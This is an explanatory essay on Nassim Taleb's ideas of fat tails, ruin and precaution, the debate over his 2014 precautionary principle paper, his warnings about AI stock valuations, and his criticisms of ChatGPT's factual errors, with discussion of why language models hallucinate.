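# Nassim Nicholas Taleb on language models, ruin and precaution about AI

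## Fat tails and ruin, the two ideas behind Taleb's caution

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a Lebanese-American writer on probability and risk and a former options trader. His books for general readers include *Fooled by Randomness*, *The Black Swan* and *Antifragile*, part of a series he calls the Incerto, and he has also published more than 70 technical papers. He is a retired professor of risk engineering at New York University, according to CROZ's speaker biography *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, and he advises Universa Investments, a hedge fund that sells protection against market crashes. His view of AI draws interest because he has long argued that no gain makes up for the risk of a total and irreversible loss. He has applied that argument to genetically modified crops, but in a 2024 interview he declined to apply it to AI.

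Taleb's argument relies on two ideas from probability. The first, fat tails, is about how large the worst events can be. The second is ruin, which is about how small risks add up when someone keeps taking them.

### Thin and fat tails

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use body weight and wealth to distinguish two kinds of randomness. Body weight has thin tails, which means that extreme cases are so rare that no single one matters much to the total. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails, which means that one extreme case can outweigh all the others together. One person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Heart attacks are thin-tailed, since no single day will account for 99% of a year's total, while pandemics and financial crises are fat-tailed.

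The simplest fat-tailed pattern is the power law. If the smallest event it covers has size 1, the chance that an event X exceeds some larger size x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent, the number that fixes how fast the chance of ever larger events falls. With a = 2, doubling the size of an event cuts its chance to a quarter, whether the step is from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The Gaussian, the bell curve that roughly fits human height, behaves quite differently. An observation more than 3 standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 draws. At 6 standard deviations the figure is about once in a billion, so this one doubling has cut the chance by a factor of more than a million, and the next doubling cuts it by far more.

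A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. With a = 1, doubling the size only halves the chance. Taleb and colleagues mistakenly associate fat tails with "larger exponents" at one point in their main text, but their appendix is correct.

The exponent also determines whether a power law has a finite mean and variance. The mean is finite only if a is greater than 1, in which case it equals a/(a − 1), and the variance is finite only if a is greater than 2. Below those thresholds, an analyst can still compute an average or a standard deviation from any list of past events, but the number never settles as the list grows, because a new record event occasionally pushes it up.

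In their appendix Taleb and colleagues draw the border between thin and fat tails by means of another property, which every power law has and some milder patterns have too. Take n independent events, and call their sum S and the largest of them M. The tails are fat if

P(S > x) / P(M > x) → 1 as x → ∞

When tails are fat, an extremely large total almost always comes from one extremely large event. As a rough illustration, under a power law with a = 2, the chance that two events both exceed 10 is 1 in 10,000, while the chance that at least one exceeds 20 is about 1 in 200. One event above 20 is therefore about fifty times more likely than two above 10. Under a Gaussian, by contrast, two observations beyond 3 standard deviations are about 900 times more likely than one beyond 6.

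This applies to very large totals. In ordinary totals, the largest event can contribute a much smaller share. Ten thousand draws from the same power law add up to around 20,000, and the largest draw usually contributes a little over 100. The largest event keeps a large share of an ordinary total, however many events there are, only when the exponent is below 1.

Taleb and colleagues trace fat tails to connection. Shocks that strike independently tend to offset one another, and their sum approaches a Gaussian, a result that mathematicians call the central limit theorem. Shocks that set off further shocks do not offset one another. The example in the 2014 paper is the crash of 2008, when banks had become so dependent on each other that trouble at a few of them cascaded through all. (Mild dependence does not break the theorem, which has versions for weakly linked events. The claim needs coupling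 as tight as the banks had.)

### What a quiet record proves

The years before 2008 also show how fat tails mislead people who learn from experience. Economic data from the 1980s onward were so steady that economists named the period the Great Moderation, and anyone who estimated the risk of a crash from those data concluded that it was low.

Someone can measure every past loss correctly and still underestimate the mean, because much of it can come from rare, large losses that may not have happened yet. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1 and a true mean of 11, each loss has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding about 66, and losses above that size supply two thirds of the mean. Someone who has recorded 100 losses has a 37% chance of having seen none that large. In that case, the average recorded loss comes to about 3.8, roughly a third of the true mean.

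Taleb's remedy is what he calls the shadow mean. He fits a tail to the largest recorded events and computes the mean implied by that tail, which accounts for events not on record. He and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo did this for the wars of the past two thousand years. No war can kill more people than are alive, so they converted the death tolls to a scale without an upper limit, fitted the tail there and converted the result back. This gives a finite mean even where a plain power law would have none. Their shadow mean was about three times the average in the historical record.

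The direction of that finding deserves more trust than the factor of three. The estimate depends on the shape of the tail, which is determined by a handful of enormous wars, and historians dispute the death tolls of several of them. Cirillo and Taleb varied the tolls to allow for such errors, but this doesn't make up for the small number of giant wars in the sample.

One disaster therefore refutes a claim of safety, while a run of safe trials supports it only weakly. Even if every trial carried a 0.3% risk of disaster, about one in twenty runs of 1,000 trials would pass without incident. Taleb and colleagues make the point with Russian roulette, which nobody would call safe just because the last player survived. But a record without disasters is no reason to assume danger either, since a safe activity would produce the same record. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the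 routes by which harm could spread.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Ruin is a loss from which the person, firm or system exposed to it cannot recover. The usual example is a gambler who has lost his last coin; another is a species that has died out. Ruin does not require fat tails. A gambler with a finite purse who bets one coin at a time on fair tosses, against a casino with unlimited funds, will eventually go broke with probability 1, even though coin tosses are not fat-tailed. Fat tails can make ruin sudden, because a single event can do as much damage as a long losing streak. The 2014 paper uses the example of a coffee cup on a table. Millions of small earthquakes leave it intact, but one large one breaks it for good.

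Suppose that an action carries a probability p of ruin. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − p, the chance of surviving it n times is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Let p be 1 in 10,000, the figure that Taleb and colleagues use. The chance of ruin is then 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 (27 years at one exposure a day) and 99.3% after 50,000. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, and the same reasoning justifies the next. Taleb and colleagues therefore want people to treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

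That conclusion holds only if the risks don't shrink too fast, a condition people usually leave out. Suppose the risk of ruin at each exposure, given survival so far, is below 1. Eventual ruin is then certain if and only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later risk is half the one before, the sum is 2 in 10,000, and the chance of ruin stays below 0.02% over any number of exposures.

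| Risk at each exposure | Ruin within 100 | Ruin within 10,000 | Ruin within 50,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 99.3% | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and so on | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.11% | Certain, after an astronomical number of exposures |
| 1 in 10,000, then half the previous risk each time | Below 0.02% | Below 0.02% | Below 0.02% | Below 0.02% |
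| Even odds that the risk is always 1 in 10,000 or always zero | 0.5% | 32% | 49.7% | 50% |

The even-odds case matters for anything new, because people often doubt whether a danger exists at all. However many times the risk is taken, the chance of ruin can't exceed the initial chance that the danger is real. The advice of Taleb and colleagues therefore depends heavily on the word "genuine".

Risks do shrink in practice. Flying became safer largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the faults they found. This works because the rest of aviation survives a crash and can learn from it. When a single event would end everything, people have only theory and near misses to learn from, and Taleb's arithmetic applies most strongly to those risks.

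### The ruin of a part and the ruin of the whole

Taleb and his colleagues treat ruin differently depending on who or what faces it. They regard a person's choice to risk everything they own as a private preference. Their rule for action, which forbids a risk outright, applies only to systemic harm, meaning harm that spreads through connections until it can reach the whole system. Most of what Taleb has said about AI companies concerns private losses.

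On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most advanced AI systems, fell 17%, wiping out $589 billion of its market value, a record for a single company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that it could build a strong model cheaply, and investors began to doubt that the world would need as many Nvidia chips as they had expected. Taleb called the fall "very little" considering the risks in the industry, according to *Black Swan's Taleb says Nvidia rout is hint of what's coming* (2025), a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried. Asked whether there could be another such drop, he replied, "Or much bigger, or two three times bigger even," as Ma (2025) reported in *'The Black Swan' author warns future selloffs could be 2-3 times worse*.

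A fall two to three times as large as 17% would be 34% to 51%. Whether one followed depends on the period considered. By early April 2025 Nvidia had lost more than a third of its value since its January high, but that decline was spread over three months and came amid alarm about American tariffs. By the summer the shares were setting new records.

In February 2026 Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. He also said that most of the gains from AI had come from a small number of firms (Asia Business Daily, *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*). IBM fell 13% on the day of the warning, its worst day since 2000, but the fall shouldn't be credited to him. Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* lists two earlier triggers. A research firm called Citrini had published a scenario of mass white-collar unemployment in 2028, and the AI company Anthropic had announced that its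 coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Software shares had already plunged on 5 February, when Anthropic released a new model (Pejic, 2026, *If the recent AI and crypto shocks upset you*).

His third warning is that the pioneers of a technology rarely keep its profits. He said this to Bloomberg Television in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview. The summary gives the example of personal computers, where Apple opened up the market but later nearly went bankrupt, and IBM took the lead but then had its own crisis. In 2025 he had pointed to AltaVista, the early search engine that Google displaced. A Chinese report from October 2026, 金融界's *"黑天鹅之父"塔勒布：股市尾部风险空前* (2026), adds his advice to look beyond the developers of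 AI models, to infrastructure and applications that gain from AI's efficiency.

Such examples illustrate the claim but do not establish how often it holds. They fit the idea of fat tails, since paying high prices for an industry's current leaders is unwise when one eventual winner takes most of the profit. They also show that a part can fail while the whole does well, as web search flourished even though AltaVista's decline hurt its owners.

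Markets in late 2026 showed the same gap. By late November, a selloff had left the Nasdaq-100, an index full of technology companies, 17% below its record, according to *If the AI Stock Crash Is Just Beginning* (Liverance, 2026). *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that loss for the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. After losing that much, an investor must triple what remains to recover. Yet the S&P 500, which covers large American companies across industries, stood near 7,400 at the start of December, about 4% lower than in mid-October and still more than a fifth above its level on the day of the DeepSeek shock.

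None of this settles whether Taleb was right, because he named no date and did not tell people to sell. He and Universa recommend that investors stay in the market and spend a small part of their portfolio on protection against a crash. The test of that advice is whether the protection pays out more over the years than it costs, so a rise or fall in the market does not settle it. Universa sells that protection, and Taleb gave the February 2026 warning at an event the fund hosted in Miami, as Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* notes. He therefore has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Some of his pessimistic warnings have also proved wrong. In early 2023 he said that investors were ill-prepared for higher interest rates, and two years later American shares had risen by almost 50%.

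One of Taleb's remarks about Nvidia concerned systemic harm, not just the fate of single firms. In January 2025 he said that so much wealth had come from so few shares that the whole economic structure was fragile. The precedent for such harm is the 2008 financial crisis. But people rebuilt after 2008, and an investor who holds crash protection can collect on it because somebody is still there to pay.

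## The 2014 precautionary principle and the objections to it

In 2014 Taleb and four co-authors proposed a much stricter version of the precautionary principle that governments had adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the Rio principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and his colleagues would forbid an action until its proposers have shown that it is almost certainly safe, but only where it risks systemic harm that could end in ruin, such as the extinction of humanity.

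### How the rule works

Someone applying the rule first asks whether the harm from an action could spread to the whole system and whether it would be irreversible. If the answer to either question is no, an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits is enough. If both answers are yes, the burden of proof is on whoever proposes the action, and they must show that it is almost certainly safe or not act. Benefits are not considered at that stage, however large they are.

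Taleb and colleagues believe that people can settle the question of spread without estimating any probability. An analyst only has to trace the connections along which harm could travel. Anyone who looks at a map of air routes, for instance, can see that a new virus could reach every continent, even while nobody knows how deadly it is. Combining the question of spread with the shape of the tails gives four cases:

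| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

A shareholder's loss in a crash belongs at the bottom left because it can be huge but need not spread. The precautionary principle applies only to cases at the bottom right.

Taleb and colleagues class nuclear energy, in small amounts, as a local risk. In Walker's 2024 interview, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb says that a small reactor exploding in California would not affect Bogotá. Engineers have also studied the dangers of radiation at length, so a country can weigh the costs and benefits of a reactor. In large quantities, nuclear energy might carry dangers nobody has seen, and Taleb and colleagues would then invoke the principle. Taleb disclosed in the paper that an association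 of American nuclear operators had paid him for a lecture in 2011. The five authors do not all agree about nuclear energy. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read, the philosopher among them, lists the nuclear industry beside modified crops as a case for the same kind of caution.

Taleb and his co-authors want severe limits on genetically modified crops. These plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers grow them as monocultures, single crops over very large areas, and in 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Corn also reaches nearly everyone through syrup, oil and starch. Their deeper objection is that genetic engineering skips the long local trial of traditional breeding, in which a bad variety fails in a few fields and dies out. An engineer can move a gene from a fish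 into a tomato, and seed companies can then sell the result across a continent. Taleb objects to releasing such organisms into nature, not to research on them.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Taleb and colleagues argue that evidence of ruin comes too late to act on, and that a run of safe trials is weak evidence of safety. They therefore reject the argument that genetically modified crops are safe because Europeans adopted potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without an ecological disaster.

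Taleb and his colleagues also treat doubt about scientific models as a reason for caution. They argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to cut emissions, although people who distrust the models often conclude that no cuts are needed. An unreliable forecast means a wider range of possible outcomes, and more of that range is ruinous. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, doubling the scale of possible losses raises the chance of passing some distant threshold from 1% to 4%. With thin tails, the same doubt may multiply the chance of ruin by far more, but in their example it rises from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is still too small to matter.

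This argument holds when doubt widens the range of possible outcomes without shifting its middle. But doubt can also be about whether a danger exists at all, in which case more doubt lowers the estimated chance of ruin. Doubt also applies to every option, so someone who distrusts the safety studies on genetically modified crops has equal reason to distrust forecasts of how the world would feed itself without them.

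Critics often object that such reasoning would keep everyone indoors, because nobody can prove that crossing the road is safe. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's death does not cause others to die, and that sensible people look before they cross. They also address the objection that nobody can prove that the Loch Ness monster does not exist, answering that the monster could harm only people who visit the lake.

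Even a real threat of ruin does not, in their view, justify every countermeasure. They would rather remove the cause of a threat, or put up barriers that stop it from spreading, than add a new intervention with side effects of its own. In the Walker interview Taleb gives the example of Mao's campaign against sparrows. The birds ate insects, and the insects multiplied once people had killed the birds. (Taleb blames the campaign for China's Great Famine, though historians give more weight to forced collectivisation and the state's seizures of grain.)

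In January 2020 three of the five authors applied the principle to a new disease. Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) put the count on 23 January at just over 500 confirmed cases in five countries. Three days later Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, called for limits on travel and drastic cuts in contact between people. They argued that estimates from past epidemics were too low because people now travel more, that early averages tend to miss the rare patients who infect dozens of others, and that deaths lag behind cases. Because less travel and contact would slow any virus, they saw no need for governments to learn this one's properties before acting.

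Later events supported that advice. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared an international emergency but recommended against travel restrictions. Taiwan and New Zealand, which closed their borders early, had very few deaths before vaccines arrived. Norman and colleagues were wrong, however, that practically all the uncertainty pointed towards something worse, because early counts also missed many mild cases, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. Covid-19 killed many millions of people but was not ruin. Norman and colleagues had expected humanity to survive any single pandemic and based their case on repeated exposure, so their argument depends on whether the risk from each new pandemic stays high enough for the total risk to keep growing.

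The note also shows that it can be unclear who bears the burden of proof, because closing a border and letting planes land are both actions. Norman and colleagues placed the burden on those who wanted to keep flying, which fits their preference for removing connections. But a government that closes a border also harms people who have not agreed to the closure.

### Does ruin cost infinitely much?

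Taleb and colleagues justify a rule that ignores benefits by treating ruin as infinitely harmful. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

By the reasoning behind the sum, the permanent loss of one beetle species is also an infinite harm. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, a reply to an early draft, Novella (2014) asked whether the argument covers any permanent harm, no matter how small. The 2014 paper avoids this problem by limiting the rule to systemic harm, but that limit does not follow from the sum. Benefits can also be permanent. The eradication of smallpox saves lives in every later generation, and one reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog doubted that the benefits of genetically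 modified crops had to be finite. If the harms and benefits are both infinite, comparing them gives no answer.

A bigger problem is that nearly every option carries some chance of ruin. Suppose one energy policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Anybody would prefer the second, but the expected harm of both is infinite, so the calculation gives no reason to choose it over the first.

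If ruin is a huge but finite loss, its probability matters again. Suppose a technology would save a million lives but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The table gives the expected number of lives lost if ruin destroys either the 8 billion people now alive or 10 quadrillion lives, most of them in the future.

| Chance of ruin | Ruin costs 8 billion lives | Ruin costs 10 quadrillion lives | Ruin costs infinitely much |
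|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion | Infinite |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 billion | Infinite |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 | Infinite |

The technology is worth having if the chance of ruin is below 1 in 8,000 on the smaller figure, or below 1 in 10 billion on the larger one. Novella imagined an experiment that could give the world cheap fusion power but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, and he would go ahead with it. If fusion saved a million lives, the experiment would be worth running under both finite columns but not under the infinite one.

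Treating ruin as a finite loss still justifies a great deal of precaution. Anyone who counts future generations must refuse a 1 in a million risk of ruin, even to save a million lives. And nobody can credibly estimate a chance as small as 1 in 10 billion for a new technology, because the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong. Much of Taleb's argument for distrusting models therefore still holds. Treating the loss as finite also fits better with the standard of proof that he and his colleagues chose, which is near-certain safety. If ruin were infinitely bad, that standard would be too weak, because any remaining doubt would still forbid the action.

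A defender could stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and instead rank options by their chance of ruin, using benefits only to break ties. This would settle the choice between the two energy policies, but it would also require letting a million people die if that lowered the chance of ruin by 1 in a trillion.

### The risks of not acting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already raised a related objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which warms the climate. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on genetically modified crops would rule out golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin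 A to people who lack the vitamin. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the losses a new thing might cause and overlook the benefits they give up by avoiding it.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin, or thin tails from fat ones. These distinctions answer most of his examples. A slow drug regulator may lead to many deaths, but the harm does not spread from patient to patient, so their rule leaves the decision to cost-benefit analysis. On power stations, the rule even gives a clear answer in favor of small reactors over fossil fuels, because a small reactor threatens only its region, while climate change threatens everyone.

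Their reply to the argument that modified crops can relieve hunger is weaker. They reasonably point to other ways of supplying vitamin A, but then compare growing the crops to fight famine with playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison works only if the crops can cause ruin, which is the point in dispute.

Read has a better answer, which is to judge precaution "in the round" and look for a third course when both of the usual ones are dangerous, such as farming that needs neither modified crops nor heavy use of pesticides. He adds that nobody has to guard against mad threats, and that telling them from credible ones takes judgement, not a formula. This is sensible advice, but it offers no way to choose when every available course carries some systemic risk. It also leaves much of what the rule was meant to settle to judgement, on which people differ.

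Failing to develop new knowledge can also be fatal. Drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, Forrester's *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* notes that the Black Death, a natural disaster, killed 30 to 60% of Europe's people, and that people need new knowledge to stop the next such disaster. Taleb and colleagues trust nature because life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, not because they think nature is kind. That record is much longer than any technology's, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers can exist only on a planet where life has survived.

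Sunstein later moved some way towards their position. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he accepts that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible, partly because people underrate the expected harm from catastrophes. On that reasoning, a very small probability of catastrophe can still leave a precaution unjustified.

### Can modified crops cause ruin?

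The journalist Ronald Bailey objects that Taleb and colleagues take for granted that modified crops can cause total ruin and then "trivially predict" it, in passages that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted as *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety*. This assumption is the weakest step in the paper, because Taleb and colleagues show that modified plants and their genes can spread, but not that ruinous harm would spread with them.

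A herbicide-tolerant grass in Oregon illustrates the difference. In 2003 wind carried its seeds out of trial fields, and nobody has managed to eradicate it since. So a modified plant can spread irreversibly, as Taleb and colleagues feared. But herbicide tolerance helps a plant only where somebody sprays that herbicide, and the grass has remained a local nuisance. Novella similarly argues that invasive species, which he considers far riskier than modified crops, can devastate an ecosystem, but that the ecosystem settles into a new balance and does not collapse.

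The Italian philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue attacks the category of genetically modified organisms in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* (2015), a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*. He compares two kinds of herbicide-tolerant maize. Engineers made one by inserting genes, while breeders made the other by mutagenesis, using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Only the first counts as genetically modified, though neither has a long history of natural selection behind it. Defenders of the 2014 paper can reply that putting a fish gene in a tomato is a bigger change than a mutation. But other modified plants contain only a rearranged gene of their own, as one of Gelman's readers pointed out, and the paper condemns all modified plants together. Tagliabue is not always fair to the paper, and writes as if it had called nuclear holocaust a local risk when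 it was discussing power stations.

Monoculture is a more plausible route to disaster, and it does not require genetic engineering. The paper's own example is the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which disease struck fields of nearly identical, conventionally bred plants.

Taleb and colleagues answer biologists who question their expertise by saying that nobody needs a carpenter to work out the odds at roulette. Gelman liked that line and is broadly sympathetic to Taleb, though he felt "unmoored" in the dispute over crops. He thinks dangers that would strike everyone at once should be treated differently from those that strike people separately, but he distrusts arguments about the burden of proof because they tend to include the risks on only one side. Several of his readers rejected the comparison with carpentry, since a gambler can't tell whether the wheel is fair without asking how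 it was built. The economist Jayson Lusk, in *Taleb on GMOs*, objects that Taleb ranks risk theorists above biologists and so protects himself from biologists' criticism. Gelman's readers are right about the wheel, because only biology can show whether a particular plant carries a risk of ruin, even though probability theory can show how such a risk accumulates.

Peter Dorman, an economist in the same discussion, offered a better argument for caution. Regulators have often tightened limits on pollutants as knowledge grew and have seldom relaxed them. If that pattern is predictable, they should set stricter limits from the start. This argument for being careful with new substances doesn't depend on infinite harm or ruin, though it applies only where the pattern holds.

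In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the evidence on engineered crops already on the market. They found no substantiated sign that food from these crops was riskier to health than other food, and no conclusive proof that the crops had caused environmental problems, though they called the evolution of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. An analysis that Gelman's readers discussed found that adopting modified crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. Weeds and yields matter when weighing costs and benefits, but they don't bear on the question of ruin.

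By Taleb's reasoning, three decades of planting genetically engineered crops commercially without a disaster prove little. Stronger evidence for their safety is that nobody has described a believable way for them to bring down the whole food system, though that does not make every future plant safe. In *The necessary “GMO” denialism and scientific consensus*, Tagliabue rejects the claim that genetic engineering is always safe as firmly as the claim that it is dangerous, and wants scientists to test each product. Traditional breeding has also produced failures, such as Lenape, a highly toxic potato he mentions in *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category*.

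Many regulators still judge organisms by the method used to make them. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, complain that an international treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, singles out organisms made with modern biotechnology regardless of the product's risk. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, welcomed a Philippine Supreme Court ruling as the first in the world to rest a decision against genetically modified crops on the precautionary principle, but the court reversed it in 2016.

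## What Taleb says about language models, and how his claims have held up

Taleb has a low opinion of what AI can do. This bears on precaution, because a program that can only repeat what most people already believe is unlikely to cause ruin. Nearly all his remarks are about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to give good answers. Most of the remarks are short posts on X, formerly Twitter, usually written in response to a particular mistake by the chatbot.

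### His remarks from 2023 to 2025

In February 2023 Taleb was briefly pleased with ChatGPT, which he said had confirmed his idea of "verbalism". Later that month he asked it for a cycling map of Atlanta, got one wrong link after another and wrote "I am done with it", according to Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Gives Up On OpenAI's ChatGPT In Frustration*.

In May 2023 Taleb posted an answer in which ChatGPT called Alexander Carathéodory a Greek representative, though he represented the Ottoman Empire at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. Taleb wrote that ChatGPT favors the obvious and so misses "BY CONSTRUCTION the ironies and nuances of history" (Benzinga's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Exposes ChatGPT's Achilles Heel* has the full post). In July he warned against using it for scholarship. The paid version had called the Scottish geneticist D. S. Falconer "Mary Falconer", and with plugins added it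 called him "Micheal" (Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Doesn't Want You To Write Your Research Paper*).

On 18 February 2024, Taleb said that ChatGPT "is ONLY useable if you know the subject very, very well" (Benzinga, 2024). He argued that only a connoisseur can detect its mistakes, and asked why anyone who knows the subject would use it. As an example, he said ChatGPT had explained the word "bar", which is Aramaic for "son", as a Yiddish shift in pronunciation. His one use for it was writing condolence letters (Benzinga's *Why Use ChatGPT*).

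In June 2024 Taleb asked ChatGPT for the Latin name of Saint Sassine, an early Christian martyr. It kept offering new answers as he rejected each one. He concluded that ChatGPT talks nonsense when it doesn't have the answer, according to U.Today's *"Black Swan" Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning* (2024). He repeated the criticism later that month.

By August 2025 Taleb had softened his view a little. He wrote that AI could help people teach themselves medicine, but that it "remains more educational than operational" and could not yet replace doctors (U.Today's *Stunning AI Prediction Comes From 'The Black Swan' Author Nassim Taleb* (2025)). This was a fair description of chatbots at the time but less fair to AI as a whole, since the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. His reported remarks from 2026 are mainly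 about AI companies' shares.

### How a Greek name produced a Greek minister

Taleb explained the Carathéodory error to Walker in 2024. He said that a search engine retrieves facts, while a language model works from how often things occur together. By his account, the model wrongly described Carathéodory as representing Greece because his name is Greek.

Suppose, for example, that the training text has 1,000 sentences in which a diplomat with a Greek surname represents a country. The country is Greece in 950 of them and the Ottoman Empire, which employed many Greeks, in the other 50. Of those 50 sentences, 20 are about Carathéodory. A model that has learned only the link between surname and country will give "Greece" a probability of 95%.

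Chatbots usually pick the next word at random in proportion to such probabilities, which Taleb calls "probability matching". The model would then name the Ottoman Empire one time in twenty. Many systems also drop unlikely words before picking. If the program keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a combined probability of 90%, it keeps only "Greece" and can never give the right answer.

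So far this supports Taleb. But training does not stop at the surname. For every word in the text, developers score the model with a penalty of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A sentence that ends in "Greece" costs 0.05. Each of the 20 sentences about Carathéodory costs 3.0, about sixty times as much. Training adjusts the model to bring the total down, and the way to do that is to use whatever distinguishes those 20 sentences from the rest. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, describes this as induction by difference-making: from an enormous number of cases, the model picks up which circumstances change the outcome. Here one such circumstance is the title "Pasha", which the Ottoman sultan conferred. It was even in the sentence that ChatGPT wrote, which called the man "Caratheodory Pasha" and then made him Greece's representative.

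A perfect predictor of historical writing would therefore get Carathéodory right, because historians do. Taleb's "by construction" is too strong, but a model does fall back on the general pattern when its training text contains little about the particular case. Kandpal and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). One large model answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten training documents were relevant to the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand were.

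Other people encountered the same kind of error. In April 2023 the philosopher Shannon Vallor complained that an event host had introduced her with a biography from ChatGPT, which listed a doctorate from Berkeley. She never attended Berkeley, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT* notes, but a philosopher could plausibly have studied there.

Taleb made a similar slip himself while telling the story. He called the diplomat the father of Constantin Carathéodory, the mathematician. The mathematician's father was another Ottoman diplomat, Stephanos Carathéodory. Alexander was his father-in-law. For two men with the same rare surname, a generation apart, father and son is the obvious guess. (Alexander also became foreign minister only some months after the Congress.)

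### Who can spot the errors?

Taleb's complaint about Saint Sassine was accurate when he made it. Later in 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of about 4,300 short factual questions chosen to be hard for its models. The models had to answer from memory. GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT that June, answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 1%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), trace much of this habit to scoring. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses when unsure scores better than one that leaves a blank. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering,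 so it should leave a blank, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

Models can learn to decline questions instead of guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got about as many right (22%), but it declined 52% and got only 26% wrong. Taleb had identified a real fault, but developers could reduce it without replacing the language model.

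Errors also became rarer in ordinary use. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on the kinds of questions ChatGPT users ask, 4.8% of GPT-5's answers with reasoning contained major factual errors, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Even at 4.8%, someone who asks twenty questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer. Results were worse for news. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found major accuracy problems in 20%.

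Anyone willing to look things up can often find these errors, connoisseur or not. A dictionary gives the origin of "bar", and the cover of Falconer's textbook gives his initials. Experts who do not look can miss much cruder mistakes. In 2023 a court fined two New York lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They were qualified to judge the law, but they had not checked that the cases existed. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that expert reviewers had read and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted.

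A made-up source is sometimes caught because its supposed author happens to be present. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, Kingsbury (2026) describes watching a conference speaker quote an article attributed to him that he had never written. Anyone else in the audience could have discovered this by searching for the article, but they had no reason to.

Taleb's claim holds in part, because experts are more likely to suspect that something is wrong, and some errors can't be found by looking up a fact. If an answer omits the one exception that matters, or gives a minor cause too much weight, a reader who does not know the subject has no name or date to check.

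His question about why an expert would use ChatGPT at all has a simple answer, which is that checking is often cheaper than doing. Suppose a task takes an expert W hours, the model gets it right with probability q, and checking takes C hours. Using the model costs C hours plus a (1 − q) chance of having to do the work anyway, so it saves time whenever

C < qW

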